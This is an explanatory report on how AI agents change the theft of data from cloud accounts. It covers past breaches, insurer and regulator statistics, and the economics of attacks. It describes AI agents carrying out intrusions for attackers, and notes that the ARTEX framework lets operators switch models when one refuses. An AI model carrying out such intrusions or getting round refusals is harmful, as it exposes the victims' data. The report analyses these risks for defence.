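# AI-enabled hacking and the security of data held in the cloud

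## How data is kept in the cloud and how it is stolen

Cloud computing means storing data and running software on another company's machines over a network. The company that owns and runs the machines is a cloud provider. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest, and there are many small hosting firms. A customer is an organisation that keeps data or software with a provider and sets who may access it. Companies, government agencies and even some whole countries now depend on cloud providers. The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts, describes the providers as custodians of "nearly unimaginable amounts of data".

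Thieves were stealing data from the cloud long before AI could help them. Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates intrusions for victims, reports in *AI risk and resilience* (2026) that attackers have since moved from asking chatbots for advice to handing parts of the work to AI agents. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so that it can take many steps towards a goal. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, are usually available only through the developer's own service, where the developer can refuse a request or close an account. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model and run it outside its developer's supervision. Cisco Talos' *Don't swing at everything* (2026) names GLM-5.2 as an example of a powerful open-weight model.

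So far, AI agents mostly repeat what human intruders already did. In the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, a yearly study by the US telecoms company Verizon, fewer than 2.5% of the observations of AI-assisted malware involved techniques with at most one known earlier example. This section therefore begins with the ordinary ways into a cloud account.

### Services and the division of security work

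*The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), from the US standards agency, sorts cloud services by how much the customer controls. A customer of an infrastructure service rents processing power, storage and networks, and installs its own operating systems and applications on them. A platform service runs the customer's own code. The provider manages the servers and operating system, while the customer controls the application and perhaps some settings around it. With a finished application, such as web-based email, the customer controls little beyond a few settings for its users. In all three cases, the provider runs the hardware and the software that divides it among customers.

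The provider and the customer each secure the parts of a cloud service they control, an arrangement the industry calls shared responsibility. A company that rents a bare machine has to install operating system patches, which are the software maker's fixes for flaws. A company that buys hosted email leaves that work to the provider. Whichever service it buys, the customer must decide who gets an account, how those people prove who they are and what each of them may open. In practice the division is less clear, because the provider chooses the default settings and decides which safeguards a customer may leave switched off.

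### How access works

A credential is a password, key or token that lets a person or program into an account. Many accounts also require a second proof, such as a code from a phone (multi-factor authentication), so that a stolen password is not enough to get in. A role is a named set of permissions that a person, program or outside company can take on, and it determines what they can do once inside. A payroll program, for instance, might have a role that lets it read one folder of salary files and nothing else. An intruder who takes over the program can do whatever its role allows, which is why each role should have only the permissions it needs.

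Programs have their own accounts and credentials, often with wide permissions, and nobody may have a full list of them. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), which draws on a study of 602 breached organisations, found that fewer than half were actively securing these accounts. Companies add more of them when they deploy AI agents for their own work.

A long-lived key works until somebody cancels it, while a short-lived key expires by itself, typically within hours, and the program using it then requests another. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) describes an intruder who entered a victim's systems in late 2025 with Amazon keys that had probably leaked in 2022, in a security incident at a password-management company. Short-lived keys would have expired three years before the intrusion. They limit how long a thief has, but not what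 the thief can reach in that time.

Customers also give outside companies access to their data. A firm that wants a chat tool to read its sales records grants the tool's maker a token, which the maker stores. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that in August 2025 attackers used stolen tokens from one such tool, Drift, to take data from its customers' accounts at Salesforce, a provider of sales software, without using the customers' passwords. Within two days the investigators had widened their warning to every token stored in Drift or connected to it. Outside companies are often slow to fix security faults in their own accounts. Of those in Verizon's data, only 23% had fully fixed missing or badly secured multi-factor authentication in the cloud, and it took almost eight months for half of the weak passwords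 and faulty permissions to disappear.

The most valuable credentials open the administrative interface, the web page or command channel through which a customer manages its whole account. Mell and Grance's definition of the cloud includes self-service, which means a customer can add machines or storage without involving anyone at the provider. An intruder with an administrator's credential doesn't need the provider's help either, and can read, copy or delete data, create new accounts and change permissions from anywhere. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes a Chinese-linked espionage group that got into the servers its victims used to manage their virtual machines (computers that exist only as software). The group copied entire machines, including some that held stores of passwords, and read the copies while they were switched off, and the security software on the originals raised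 no alarm.

### The course of an intrusion

To get in, an intruder first needs a working credential, a setting that leaves something open to the internet, or a flaw in software that outsiders can reach. A flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker has issued a fix is called a zero-day. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reports that zero-day exploitation is becoming more common. Even after a flaw is made public and a patch is available, each customer remains exposed until it installs the patch on its own machines. Google Cloud saw attackers installing cryptocurrency miners on victims' machines within about 48 hours of the December 2025 disclosure of React2Shell, a flaw in a popular toolkit for building websites.

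The intruder then lists the storage, machines, users and further credentials visible to the captured account. Mandiant recorded searches through files and directories in about a third of its cases in 2025. If the account cannot open the data the intruder wants, the intruder tries to gain more permissions. This often takes no great technical skill, because staff leave keys in program code and settings files. In several cases that Google Cloud describes, intruders with stolen tokens for GitHub, where programmers keep code, found unprotected database credentials in the code and used them to get into other systems.

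In the last step, attackers copy the data, which can look like ordinary business activity. One criminal group telephoned employees while posing as the IT help desk and persuaded them to authorise a genuine Salesforce tool for exporting records in bulk. Another moved data directly from victims' databases to Amazon storage that it controlled, which helped it avoid detection. The median intrusion that Mandiant investigated in 2025 went unnoticed for 12 days in the Americas and 20 days in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Google Cloud describes a much longer intrusion, in which an Iranian-linked group kept its access for over two years and removed nearly a terabyte of data.

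Not every theft involves all of these steps. If the first credential an attacker obtains already gives access to the data, they have little need to explore and no need to gain further permissions.

### Capital One, Snowflake and Microsoft

In 2019 a former Amazon engineer stole data from Capital One, a US bank that rented machines and storage from Amazon. The bank had misconfigured a firewall in front of one of its web applications, which let the engineer send a request through it to the internal service that issues short-lived keys to rented machines. The service returned keys with the firewall's permissions. These allowed the engineer to list and read the bank's stored files, which is much more access than a firewall needs. The files held data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada, most of them credit card applicants. Capital One learned of the theft about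 four months later, from an outsider's email. Amazon said that its systems had worked as designed and that the bank's configuration was at fault, but later that year it released a version of the key service that is harder to exploit in this way.

In 2024 a criminal group used stolen passwords to log in to many customers' accounts on Snowflake, a service in which companies store and analyse large amounts of data. The group did not need to break into Snowflake's own systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Breaches Snowflake Customers, Victims Extorted* reports that 165 organisations were warned of possible exposure, and Computer Weekly's *More than 160 Snowflake customers hit in targeted data theft spree* names the bank Santander and the ticket seller Ticketmaster among the victims. According to Malpedia's *UNC5537*, the passwords came from infostealers, malicious programs that collect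 saved logins from infected computers, and the accounts had no multi-factor authentication. Some passwords had not been changed for years. The group then demanded money from the companies, and made more than $2 million according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Unpacking the 2024 Snowflake Data Breach*. Under shared responsibility, the customers were responsible for securing their logins, though the provider could have stopped most of these logins by requiring a second factor.

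By contrast, customers could have done almost nothing to prevent the Microsoft intrusion of 2023. A group linked to the Chinese state, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, read mailboxes in Microsoft's hosted email service by forging the tokens that give users access. This required a signing key, the secret a provider uses to mark tokens as genuine, and the group had one that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Microsoft had planned to retire that key in March 2021, but it replaced such keys by hand and stopped doing so entirely after the procedure led to a major outage. It also had no automatic alert for keys that were too old. A separate flaw in how the email service checked tokens allowed the group to use a consumer key to open business and government mailboxes as well.

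The Cyber Safety Review Board counted 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals among the victims, including the US commerce secretary. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The State Department discovered the intrusion, but only because it paid for a premium licence with more detailed logs and had written its own alert that used them. The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that other providers had controls Microsoft lacked. Nine months after the discovery, Microsoft still did not know how the key was stolen, though it had drawn up 46 hypotheses.

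### How breaches begin now

Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that software flaws have overtaken stolen credentials as the most common way for attackers to get in, for the first time in the 19 years of Verizon's study. *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) also ranks flaws first across all of Mandiant's investigations, but they account for few of the company's cloud cases.

| Source and sample | Period | Began with a software flaw | Other leading routes |
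|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, breaches of all kinds | Nov 2024 to Oct 2025 | 31% | Phishing 16%, credential abuse 13% |
| Mandiant, all investigations | 2025 | 32% | Voice phishing 11%, email phishing 6% |
| Mandiant, cloud cases only | 2025 | 6% | Voice phishing 23%, outside companies 17%, stolen credentials 16% |
| Google Cloud, Mandiant cases on major clouds and hosted applications | Jul to Dec 2025 | 2% | Identity 83%, misconfiguration 7% |
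| Google Cloud, incidents on its own platform | Jul to Dec 2025 | 44.5% | Weak or missing credentials 27.2%, misconfiguration 21% |

Verizon's figures cover all kinds of computer systems, including the office networks and internet-facing equipment that organisations run themselves, so they are a poor guide to the cloud. The two sets of figures in Google Cloud's report both concern the cloud but differ, most likely because they count different things. The incidents on Google's platform include many in which attackers broke into a rented machine through the customer's unpatched software, sometimes only to mine cryptocurrency. Mandiant's cases include hosted applications, where the customer runs no software that could go unpatched, and 73% of them involved attackers who were after data. Mandiant's "identity" category is also broad, covering phishing, stolen credentials, tokens held by outside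 companies and even dishonest insiders. Mandiant's figures are more relevant to the theft of data from cloud accounts, and they show attackers misusing access far more often than exploiting software flaws.

That may be changing. On Google's platform, weak or missing credentials fell from 47.1% of entries in the first half of 2025 to 27.2% in the second, while entry through software rose steeply. The exact size of that rise is unclear because Google Cloud gives the same first-half figure, 2.9%, for both software entry as a whole and one narrower class of flaw. The company suggests that its safer default settings pushed attackers towards software, an explanation that reflects well on the company. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers attribute the similar shift in their data more to organisations falling behind with patches than to attackers' use of AI.

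None of these counts lists failures at the provider separately. Google Cloud states that the software attacks on its platform did not breach its core infrastructure, and intrusions as large as the Microsoft case seem to be rare, but outsiders cannot easily check this. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that providers do not always disclose flaws in their own systems when customers do not need to act, and in 2023 only Microsoft could identify most of the victims.

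## What it would mean for cloud data to become more vulnerable

The claim that AI makes cloud data more vulnerable can mean that attackers make more attempts, that a larger share of attempts succeed, that each successful attack takes more data, or that each stolen record does more harm to the person or company it describes. These four quantities can move in different directions, and most safeguards affect only one or two of them. For example, giving a role few permissions limits how much data an attacker who takes over that role can steal, but it doesn't keep the attacker out.

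### Attempts, successes, data and harm

The number of breaches depends on the first two quantities:

breaches = attempts × chance of success

Multiplying the result by the average number of records taken, and then by the average harm per record, gives the total harm.

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 companies keep data in the cloud and attackers try each of them once a year. If 2% of the attempts succeed, there are 20 breaches. AI then makes attempts take so little effort that attackers try each company ten times a year, while better defences lower the chance of success to 0.5%. Of the 10,000 attempts, 50 succeed. There are 2.5 times as many breaches, although each attempt is only a quarter as likely to work. Defenders would have had to lower the chance of success to 0.2% to keep the number of breaches at 20.

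Each system in the example is safer in the sense that it stops a larger share of attempted attacks. Yet a given company's chance of at least one breach during the year has risen from 2% to almost 5%, assuming the ten attempts are independent. An engineer testing a new safeguard cares about the chance per attempt, while a company deciding where to keep its data cares about the yearly figure. They could disagree about whether security had improved and both be right.

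A lower chance of success doesn't prove that defences have improved, either. Suppose instead that there are 10,000 companies and that attackers used to try only the 1,000 easiest, breaking into 2% of them. With AI they also try the other 9,000, and break into one in 300. That again makes 50 breaches from 10,000 attempts, so the success rate has fallen from 2% to 0.5% even though no company has changed its defences. Something like this may be happening to small businesses. The US cyber insurer At-Bay says ransomware groups, which lock or steal a victim's files and demand money, scan widely for vulnerable equipment and attack whatever they find. According to its *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026), ransomware claims became 21% more frequent in 2025 among companies with under $25 million in revenue, the steepest rise of any size group.

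The formula also needs a fixed definition of an attempt. Switzerland's cybersecurity agency warns that AI agents change methods when defences respond and can run many attacks in parallel, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). If each change of method counts as a new attempt, such agents make many attempts, most of which fail, but if a whole campaign against one customer counts as one attempt, they have raised the chance of success. The second definition is closer to the customer's concern, which is whether someone else obtains its data.

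Insurers similarly divide risk into frequency and severity, which Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) defines as the number of claims per policy and the average cost per claim. Frequency roughly corresponds to attempts multiplied by the chance of success, because an insurer rarely hears of attempts that fail. Severity combines the amount of data lost with the harm per record, and adds costs such as lost business. Insurers can therefore show that losses have changed, but not which of the four quantities changed.

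Their latest figures also differ. Coalition, another cyber insurer, found that 1.54% of its policies led to a claim in 2025, up 3% from the year before, while the average loss fell by 19% to $116,000. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) reports that Coalition credited better security practices and faster responses. At-Bay's claims became 7% more frequent, and their average cost reached a record $221,000. Chubb's *2026 EMEA Cyber Claims Report* (2026), which covers Europe and the UK, reports that claim frequency reached a five-year low among mid-size and large businesses but rose sharply among small ones. The three companies insure different businesses in different countries, so all these figures may be right. At-Bay also attributes much of its increase to third-party liability claims, which come mainly from class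 actions and privacy lawsuits and need not involve a security failure.

The evidence that thieves are taking more data each time is clearer. Hinton (2026), in *Ransomware Victim Counts Held Flat. The Stolen Data Didn't*, reports an analysis by the security company Zscaler of the websites where ransomware groups name their victims. The groups named 7,366 victims between April 2025 and March 2026, 3% fewer than in the year before. In that period, the ten groups that leaked the most increased the total amount of data they stole by 275.8%, to 896.2 terabytes. Zscaler offers several possible reasons, including AI tools for exploring systems and analysing data, more efficient operations and a change of targets, but doesn't settle on one. A terabyte of video may contain fewer sensitive facts than a small file of medical records, so the increase in harm could be much larger or smaller than the increase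 in volume.

Harm per record is the hardest of the four to measure. IBM put the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million in its 2026 study, 12% more than a year earlier, and found that AI-driven attacks added about $1 million per breach. The study covers only organisations that had suffered a breach, so it doesn't measure how likely a breach is. Its figures also don't separate larger thefts from more harmful records, and AI-driven attacks may cost more because attackers who use AI choose richer victims. Ransom payments are just as hard to interpret. Hinton (2026) reports in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* that among clients of the security company GuidePoint, the share who paid fell from 50% to just under 21% in a year, while the average payment rose by 34% to $321,000. Only about six clients paid in the latest quarter.

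### Cases at the edge of the definition

An intrusion is any unauthorised entry into a system. It becomes a data breach only if someone unauthorised obtains data. Capital One and Snowflake's customers clearly suffered both, but some cloud attacks are harder to classify.

Some thieves use a stolen cloud key only to run AI models at the customer's expense. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public ledger of attacks involving AI, includes several such cases. Using a key this way is an intrusion, but it isn't a data breach unless the thieves also read the customer's files. Cases without a breach don't belong in a count of stolen data, though they are still evidence of weak protection. The same key may also have opened the customer's storage, in which case the data stayed private only because the thieves wanted something else.

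A thief who copies an encrypted database without the decryption key cannot read it. It makes most sense to count a breach from the moment the thief can read the data, which may be years after the copying if the key leaks later. But cloud storage commonly decrypts files automatically for any account with permission to read them, so an intruder with the right credential gets readable data. Encryption gives much stronger protection when the key is kept where the captured account cannot reach it.

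A foothold is access that an intruder has gained and can come back to. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre found that some AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026 had left attackers with footholds for further work by agents. A foothold that nobody uses is an intrusion but not a data breach. The intruder who creates a foothold doesn't have to be the one who uses it, since brokers sell ways into companies' systems. In an interview for *Ransomware Crews Haven't Needed AI To Get In* (Hinton, 2026), Lauren Winchester, who leads cyber risk services at the insurer Travelers, said that cheap access from brokers still works well for ransomware groups. AI could therefore increase the supply of footholds some time before breaches rise, and a count of breaches alone would miss the early change.

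### The cloud before AI and the cloud now

Any claim that the cloud has become more vulnerable needs a point of comparison. A comparison with the cloud before attackers had AI would not by itself show the effect of AI, because breaches were becoming more common anyway. Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) puts businesses at twice the risk of a cyber incident that they faced five years earlier. At-Bay's claim frequency, indexed to 100 in 2021, was 96 in 2022, 121 in 2023, 140 in 2024 and 150 in 2025. The largest yearly rise, about 26%, came in 2023, a year for which *AI Hacking Incidents* lists only five attacks. At-Bay attributes the low figure for 2022 partly to the war in Ukraine, which disrupted criminal groups in Russia and Ukraine, so some of the rise in 2023 was a recovery.

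A fair test of AI's effect would compare 2026 with the same year without AI, which nobody can observe. Investigators can still look for other causes of a rise in attacks. A large one in 2025 was a ransomware group called Akira, which concentrated on companies that used SonicWall network equipment. At-Bay found that Akira caused more than 40% of its ransomware claims that year and drove a 53% surge in their frequency in the second half. Someone who saw only the totals might easily have attributed the surge to AI. In late 2026, Winchester thought that most ransomware groups could use AI to find new ways in but had not needed to.

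The number of cloud breaches also depends on how much data is stored there. If twice as many companies keep their records in the cloud and each faces the same risk as before, breaches will double even though no company has become more vulnerable. Measuring breaches per customer corrects for this growth. Insurers can calculate such a rate because they know how many policies they have sold, but their published rates generally cover all of a policyholder's systems, not just those in the cloud.

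Most of the insurers' figures also stop at the end of 2025, while the British agency dates its "marked rise in AI-assisted cyber attacks" to September 2026. GuidePoint counted a record 2,760 ransomware victims in the third quarter of 2026, after a year in which Zscaler had found almost no change. The two companies count separately, so their figures can't be combined to measure the increase, but the flat numbers up to March 2026 are now out of date.

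### The cloud and a customer's own servers

A company that takes its data out of the cloud usually moves it to its own servers. For the company, comparing the cloud's security with that of its own servers is more useful than comparing it with the cloud's past security, because the company can choose where to keep its data.

The main argument for the cloud is that a provider can fix a flaw once for all of its customers, without waiting for each of them to install a patch. At-Bay's *6 key findings from the 2025 InsurSec rankings report* recommends remote access services with "centralized cloud-based patching" for this reason. Large providers also employ security specialists whom a small firm could not afford. But a provider holds the data of many customers, so one failure can expose them all. Anyone in the world who has the right credential can also get into a customer's account.

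Attacks on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software for organisations, illustrate the first argument. In July 2025 attackers exploited flaws that an earlier update had only partly fixed. Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025) states that the flaws affected only servers that customers ran themselves, and that SharePoint Online, which Microsoft hosts, was "not impacted". Cloudwards' *Microsoft Issues Patches for SharePoint Server Zero-Day Vulnerability*, citing The Washington Post, lists US federal and state agencies, universities and energy companies among the victims. Microsoft published its first guidance on 19 July and released fixes for all supported versions by 21 July. Each customer then had to install the fix, replace the server's cryptographic keys and restart its web software.

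The hosted version did not have the flaws, so the attacks don't show how quickly Microsoft would have patched it. This makes the case weaker evidence for central patching. Running their own servers exposed customers to these attacks, but it would have helped against the 2023 Microsoft intrusion, which struck the company's hosted email service.

A virtual private network (VPN) lets staff outside the office connect to their company's internal systems. In *Performance of email security slips as email-related cyber incidents increase 30%*, which uses claims from 2024, the insurer At-Bay found that businesses running their own VPN devices were nearly four times as likely to suffer a ransomware attack as those with a cloud-based VPN or none. Businesses using Cisco or Citrix VPNs had 6.8 times the risk of those with no detectable VPN.

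At-Bay's figures from 2025 claims suggest that the problem has continued. VPNs were the way in for 73% of ransomware attacks with a known entry point, up from 66% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. Adding tools that show a remote user the screen of an office computer brings the 2025 total to 87%. The fourfold difference in the 2024 figures is more useful, because these percentages are shares of attacks and don't measure how much riskier a company with a VPN is than one without.

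Even that number compares how companies connect, and only indirectly where they keep their data. A business with its own VPN device probably has its own servers behind it, which a ransomware group can lock. A business without one may be smaller, or may keep everything in hosted applications. Ransomware claims can also omit thefts in which someone copies files from a hosted application without locking anything. At-Bay sells security monitoring as well as insurance, so it has an interest in how customers respond to such findings. Still, a fourfold difference is large, and it undermines the idea that a company's own servers are safe because they are out of reach. Most companies have set up remote access to those servers for their staff, and attackers use it.

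Concentrating many companies' data at one provider does the most damage when something goes wrong there. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) reports that an attack on a single service, KARTE, on 13 November 2026 led to data breaches affecting about 2,200 companies. The Tokyo firm MM Research Institute counted 237 breaches of all kinds that November, including 52 at companies that provide cloud-based business services such as email distribution. Until the summer, it had found fewer than ten a month at such companies. At-Bay traced 14% of its 2025 claims to a policyholder's supplier or client. These claims averaged $145,000, and At-Bay considers the incidents behind them virtually impossible for the policyholder to prevent.

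Averages can hide this kind of risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 companies keep data on their own servers and each has a 2% chance of a breach in a year, so about 20 lose data annually. They then all move to one provider, which has a 0.5% chance each year of a failure that exposes everyone. Leaving aside breaches of individual accounts, the average falls to five companies a year. But all 1,000 companies now lose data at once, about once in 200 years. Most of the companies would be right to move, but a government worried about a national emergency might prefer 20 separate breaches a year.

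On this evidence, whether data is safer in the cloud depends on the customer and on how the attack begins. The cloud protects best against flaws in software that the customer would otherwise have to patch, and small organisations with nobody to do the patching benefit most. By itself, it does little to stop an attacker who has a stolen password. The customer is worse off than with its own servers when the security failure is at the provider, and its only protection is to choose the provider carefully.

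### Why counts of attacks mislead

Daniel Miessler, a security writer, compiles *AI Hacking Incidents* from published reports. By 17 November 2026 he had listed 289 attacks since the start of 2023 in which attackers had used AI or were credibly suspected of it. Of these, 5 date from 2023, 27 from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 177 from 2026, which still had six weeks left.

Miessler grades each entry by the strength of the evidence for AI use. For the 146 "confirmed" attacks, the AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator has said that attackers used AI and has evidence such as recovered instructions to a model. For the 110 "strong" entries, a credible security firm or agency has inferred AI use from traces such as code that a model seems to have written. The other 33 are "suspected", often based on one second-hand account or the attacker's own boast. Only 57 of the 289 entries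 have sources from two or more independent publishers.

A "confirmed" entry in the ledger may not involve stolen data or even a successful attack. Some entries are frauds in which criminals imitated an executive's face or voice to get money, and some of those attempts failed. The ledger therefore can't provide the number of attempts or breaches for the formula. It is more useful for showing how attackers use AI. Entries describing AI carrying out the attack work itself rose from none of 27 in 2024 to 13 of 80 in 2025 and 79 of 177 in 2026. A general increase in reporting would not by itself raise the share of such entries, though publishers may favour the more dramatic cases.

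The ledger carries a warning that its totals reflect "what got noticed and written up", and Miessler (2026) adds in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* that he has certainly missed some cases and got others wrong. Part of the growth may come from closer attention, since AI companies and security firms now look for AI in attacks they would once have described without it. Other attacks never reach the ledger. Italy's national incident response team found that each action by an AI agent looks like normal traffic on its own. An attacker who runs an open-weight model also leaves no record with an AI company, which removes one of the main ways to confirm that AI was involved. It isn't possible to say which of these errors is larger.

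Counts of tools can also mislead because many of the tools have no known use in attacks. An attack framework is software that directs AI agents through an intrusion. The Swiss agency found that the number freely available online had nearly doubled since October 2026. Of the 154 frameworks on a separate list kept by Miessler, attackers have used 14 in known operations, and he could link only seven to confirmed breaches.

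Success rates taken from reported cases are no more reliable. In late November 2026 the Swiss agency announced its first five confirmed attacks by AI agents, four of which had succeeded. As an estimate of an attack's chance of success, 80% is almost certainly far too high, because the victims came forward voluntarily, and an organisation that stopped an attack might never have noticed it or had any reason to report it. The agency had earlier described every known case as successful and did not explain why its count had changed.

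Breach reports required by law depend less on publicity. Companies in Japan must notify the regulator within three to five days of discovering a breach of personal data. The figures below cover reports of unauthorised access and come from the Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026).

| Month in 2026 | Reports | More than 1 million people affected | Number affected unknown |
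|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 6 | 5 |
| May | 163 | 0 | 11 |
| June | 185 | 1 | 15 |
| July | 212 | 2 | 10 |
| August | 235 | 5 | 15 |
| September | 303 | 5 | 57 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 22 | 197 |

The daily rate of reports in the first half of October was about five times that of September. *Double Trouble* (2026) compares the total since April, 2,094, with 1,256 in the whole of the previous financial year. The 830 Japanese reports are not directly comparable with the 177 attacks in Miessler's ledger, because the reports cover one country and include attacks without AI, while the ledger covers the world and includes only attacks with AI. Still, the difference suggests that only a small share of attacks become published cases.

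The regulator's figures are preliminary and include suspected leaks as well as proven ones, so they could count a case in which an attacker gained access but never used it. A company and the contractor holding its data may both report the same event, so a breach at one cloud service can produce many reports. The figures also leave out government bodies and, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), financial and telecoms firms. The headline's total of 260 million is about twice Japan's population because many people are counted in several breaches.

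Other counts for Japan are much lower but also rose. Haberler's *Japon şirketlerinde yapay zekayla veri ihlalleri arttı, ekimde 193 vaka bildirildi* (2026) reports 193 incidents at Japanese companies in all of October, 138% more than in September. ScanNetSecurity's *上場企業の個人情報漏えい事故 過去最多更新* (2026) describes a survey by Tokyo Shoko Research, a credit research firm, in which leaks and losses of personal data at listed companies and their subsidiaries reached a record high. Because several counts rose, Japan very probably did see a real increase, though the growth in separate intrusions may have been closer to twofold than fivefold.

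How much of this AI caused is less certain. *Double Trouble* reports that attackers are believed to have used AI in many of the breaches, but the regulator's table does not record whether they did. ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026) reports that in late October Japan's National Cybersecurity Office found that leaks from cyberattacks had risen sharply during the year, but said only that attackers may have used AI to research targets and break into them.

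## What an intrusion costs and how AI changes the cost

Counts of attacks cannot yet show how much of the rise in 2026 AI caused, but there is an economic reason to expect AI to cause one. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that attackers left many badly defended companies alone because there were too few skilled intruders to attack them all. Applied to data in the cloud, their argument has four premises:

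1. Breaking into an organisation's systems takes skilled human work, and the people who can do it are scarce.
2. AI agents can do much of that work for far less money.
3. Cheaper attempts make it profitable to attack organisations that attackers used to leave alone.
4. Many cloud customers have been safe mainly because they weren't worth the effort.

If all four hold, these customers will face more intrusion attempts and, unless their defences improve, more breaches. If most customers already had strong defences, most of the additional attempts would fail.

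### The break-even rule

An attacker who is after money gains on average from an attack if

chance of success × value of the data to the attacker > cost of the attempt

The value of an attack to the attacker is what they can earn from it, which may be far less than the harm to the people whose records they steal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack on a small company has a 2% chance of success and that the company's data would earn the attacker $5,000. The average return is $100, so the attack is worth attempting only if it costs less than that. If an attempt costs $400, the attacker would lose $300 on average, so they leave the company alone. If AI cuts the cost to $20, the same attack makes an average profit of $80, although the company's data and defences have not changed.

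An attack that costs $400 and has a 2% chance of success is profitable on average only if the data is worth more than $20,000 to the thief. If the cost falls to $20, the threshold falls to $1,000. The number of new targets depends on how many companies hold data worth between those two amounts. If 10 companies in 1,000 hold data worth more than $20,000 and 300 hold data worth more than $1,000, the number of worthwhile targets rises thirtyfold. But if almost all of the other 990 companies hold data worth less than $1,000, the cheaper attack adds few targets.

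The rule doesn't account for limits on the attacker's time. An intruder who can manage only 50 attacks a year will choose the 50 most profitable, so a company may not be attacked even though attacking it would be profitable. AI agents ease this limit as well, because one operator can run many of them at once.

The cost of an attempt has several parts, and AI does not affect them all equally.

| Part of the cost | With human intruders | With AI agents |
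|---|---|---|
| Skill | Trained people, whom software firms also want to hire | Much lower, since the model and framework supply most of it |
| Working time | Hours or days of attention per target | Much lower |
| Search | A person checks the likeliest weaknesses | Lower, and the search covers more |
| Failed attempts | Each one uses up skilled time | Lower, since a retry costs little |
| Risk of arrest | Small per attack, but enough to deter some people | Unclear |

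In the worked case, the $400 might consist of $380 for skilled work, $10 for rented machines and $10 for the risk of arrest (the cost of a conviction multiplied by its small probability). With AI agents, the attacker might spend $5 on the operator's time and $5 on models and machines. If the risk of arrest still costs $10, it makes up half of the new $20 total.

### Skilled labour before AI agents

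Before AI agents, a person had to choose the target, find a way in and work through systems that differed from one company to the next. Murphy and Stone think software could not do most of this reliably. They point to research on Conti, a ransomware group whose job openings required considerable knowledge and training. They also cite a finding that specialists took about three weeks on average to turn a software flaw into a working attack, and that their knowledge went out of date within about three years.

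This evidence is indirect. Nobody has counted the world's skilled intruders, and Murphy and Stone infer the shortage largely from the fact that vulnerable companies far outnumbered attacks. The premise also fits some cloud thefts less well. The group that stole data from Snowflake's customers used stolen passwords, which takes less skill than exploiting a flaw. But someone still had to find out which logins worked and what they gave access to, and that takes time when there are thousands to try.

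### What attack frameworks replace

The framework attackers used most in autumn 2026 was ARTEX, a Chinese system for authorised security testing released in July. An operator gives it a goal and connects it to a model. Its agents then plan a series of steps, run ordinary security tools against the target, read the results and decide what to do next. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the operator can switch to another model if one refuses.

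On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned about such frameworks in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the four advantages that the agency found over a human attacker. An agent exploits a weakness within minutes of discovering it. It tries every address, input and credential it finds, while a person would usually try only the promising ones. It reads the error messages from a failed attempt and adjusts the next one. It is also cheap to run on many targets. Speed and low running cost reduce what the attacker spends, while exhaustive search and learning from failure raise the chance of success. AI can therefore change both sides of the break-even rule.

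Recent attacks suggest that the operator may have to contribute little. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which an attacker named a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked a model to find a way in, without telling it which services to examine or how. After 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw in how the organisation's software handled database queries. CrowdStrike also tracked a Chinese-linked espionage group, Vapor Panda, which used ARTEX AI agents against more than 200 organisations. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that a single control server directed attacks at organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. Most targets on a list that long probably escape, but the group got deep into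 the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries.

Skilled people still had to build the ARTEX framework, but anyone could then copy it for free. Its developer withdrew the code in October 2026 after attacks on South Korean banks, but could not take back the copies. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control pages open to the internet, 90% of which first appeared after the withdrawal. The researchers counted internet addresses, so one operator may account for several. Some operators may also be running legitimate tests.

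Skill still matters. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, attributed the growing risk to the use of AI by "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals". He was writing about finding hidden software flaws, which is harder than looking for a default password. The evidence that AI replaces skilled labour is strongest for attacks on known kinds of weakness.

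### What real campaigns cost

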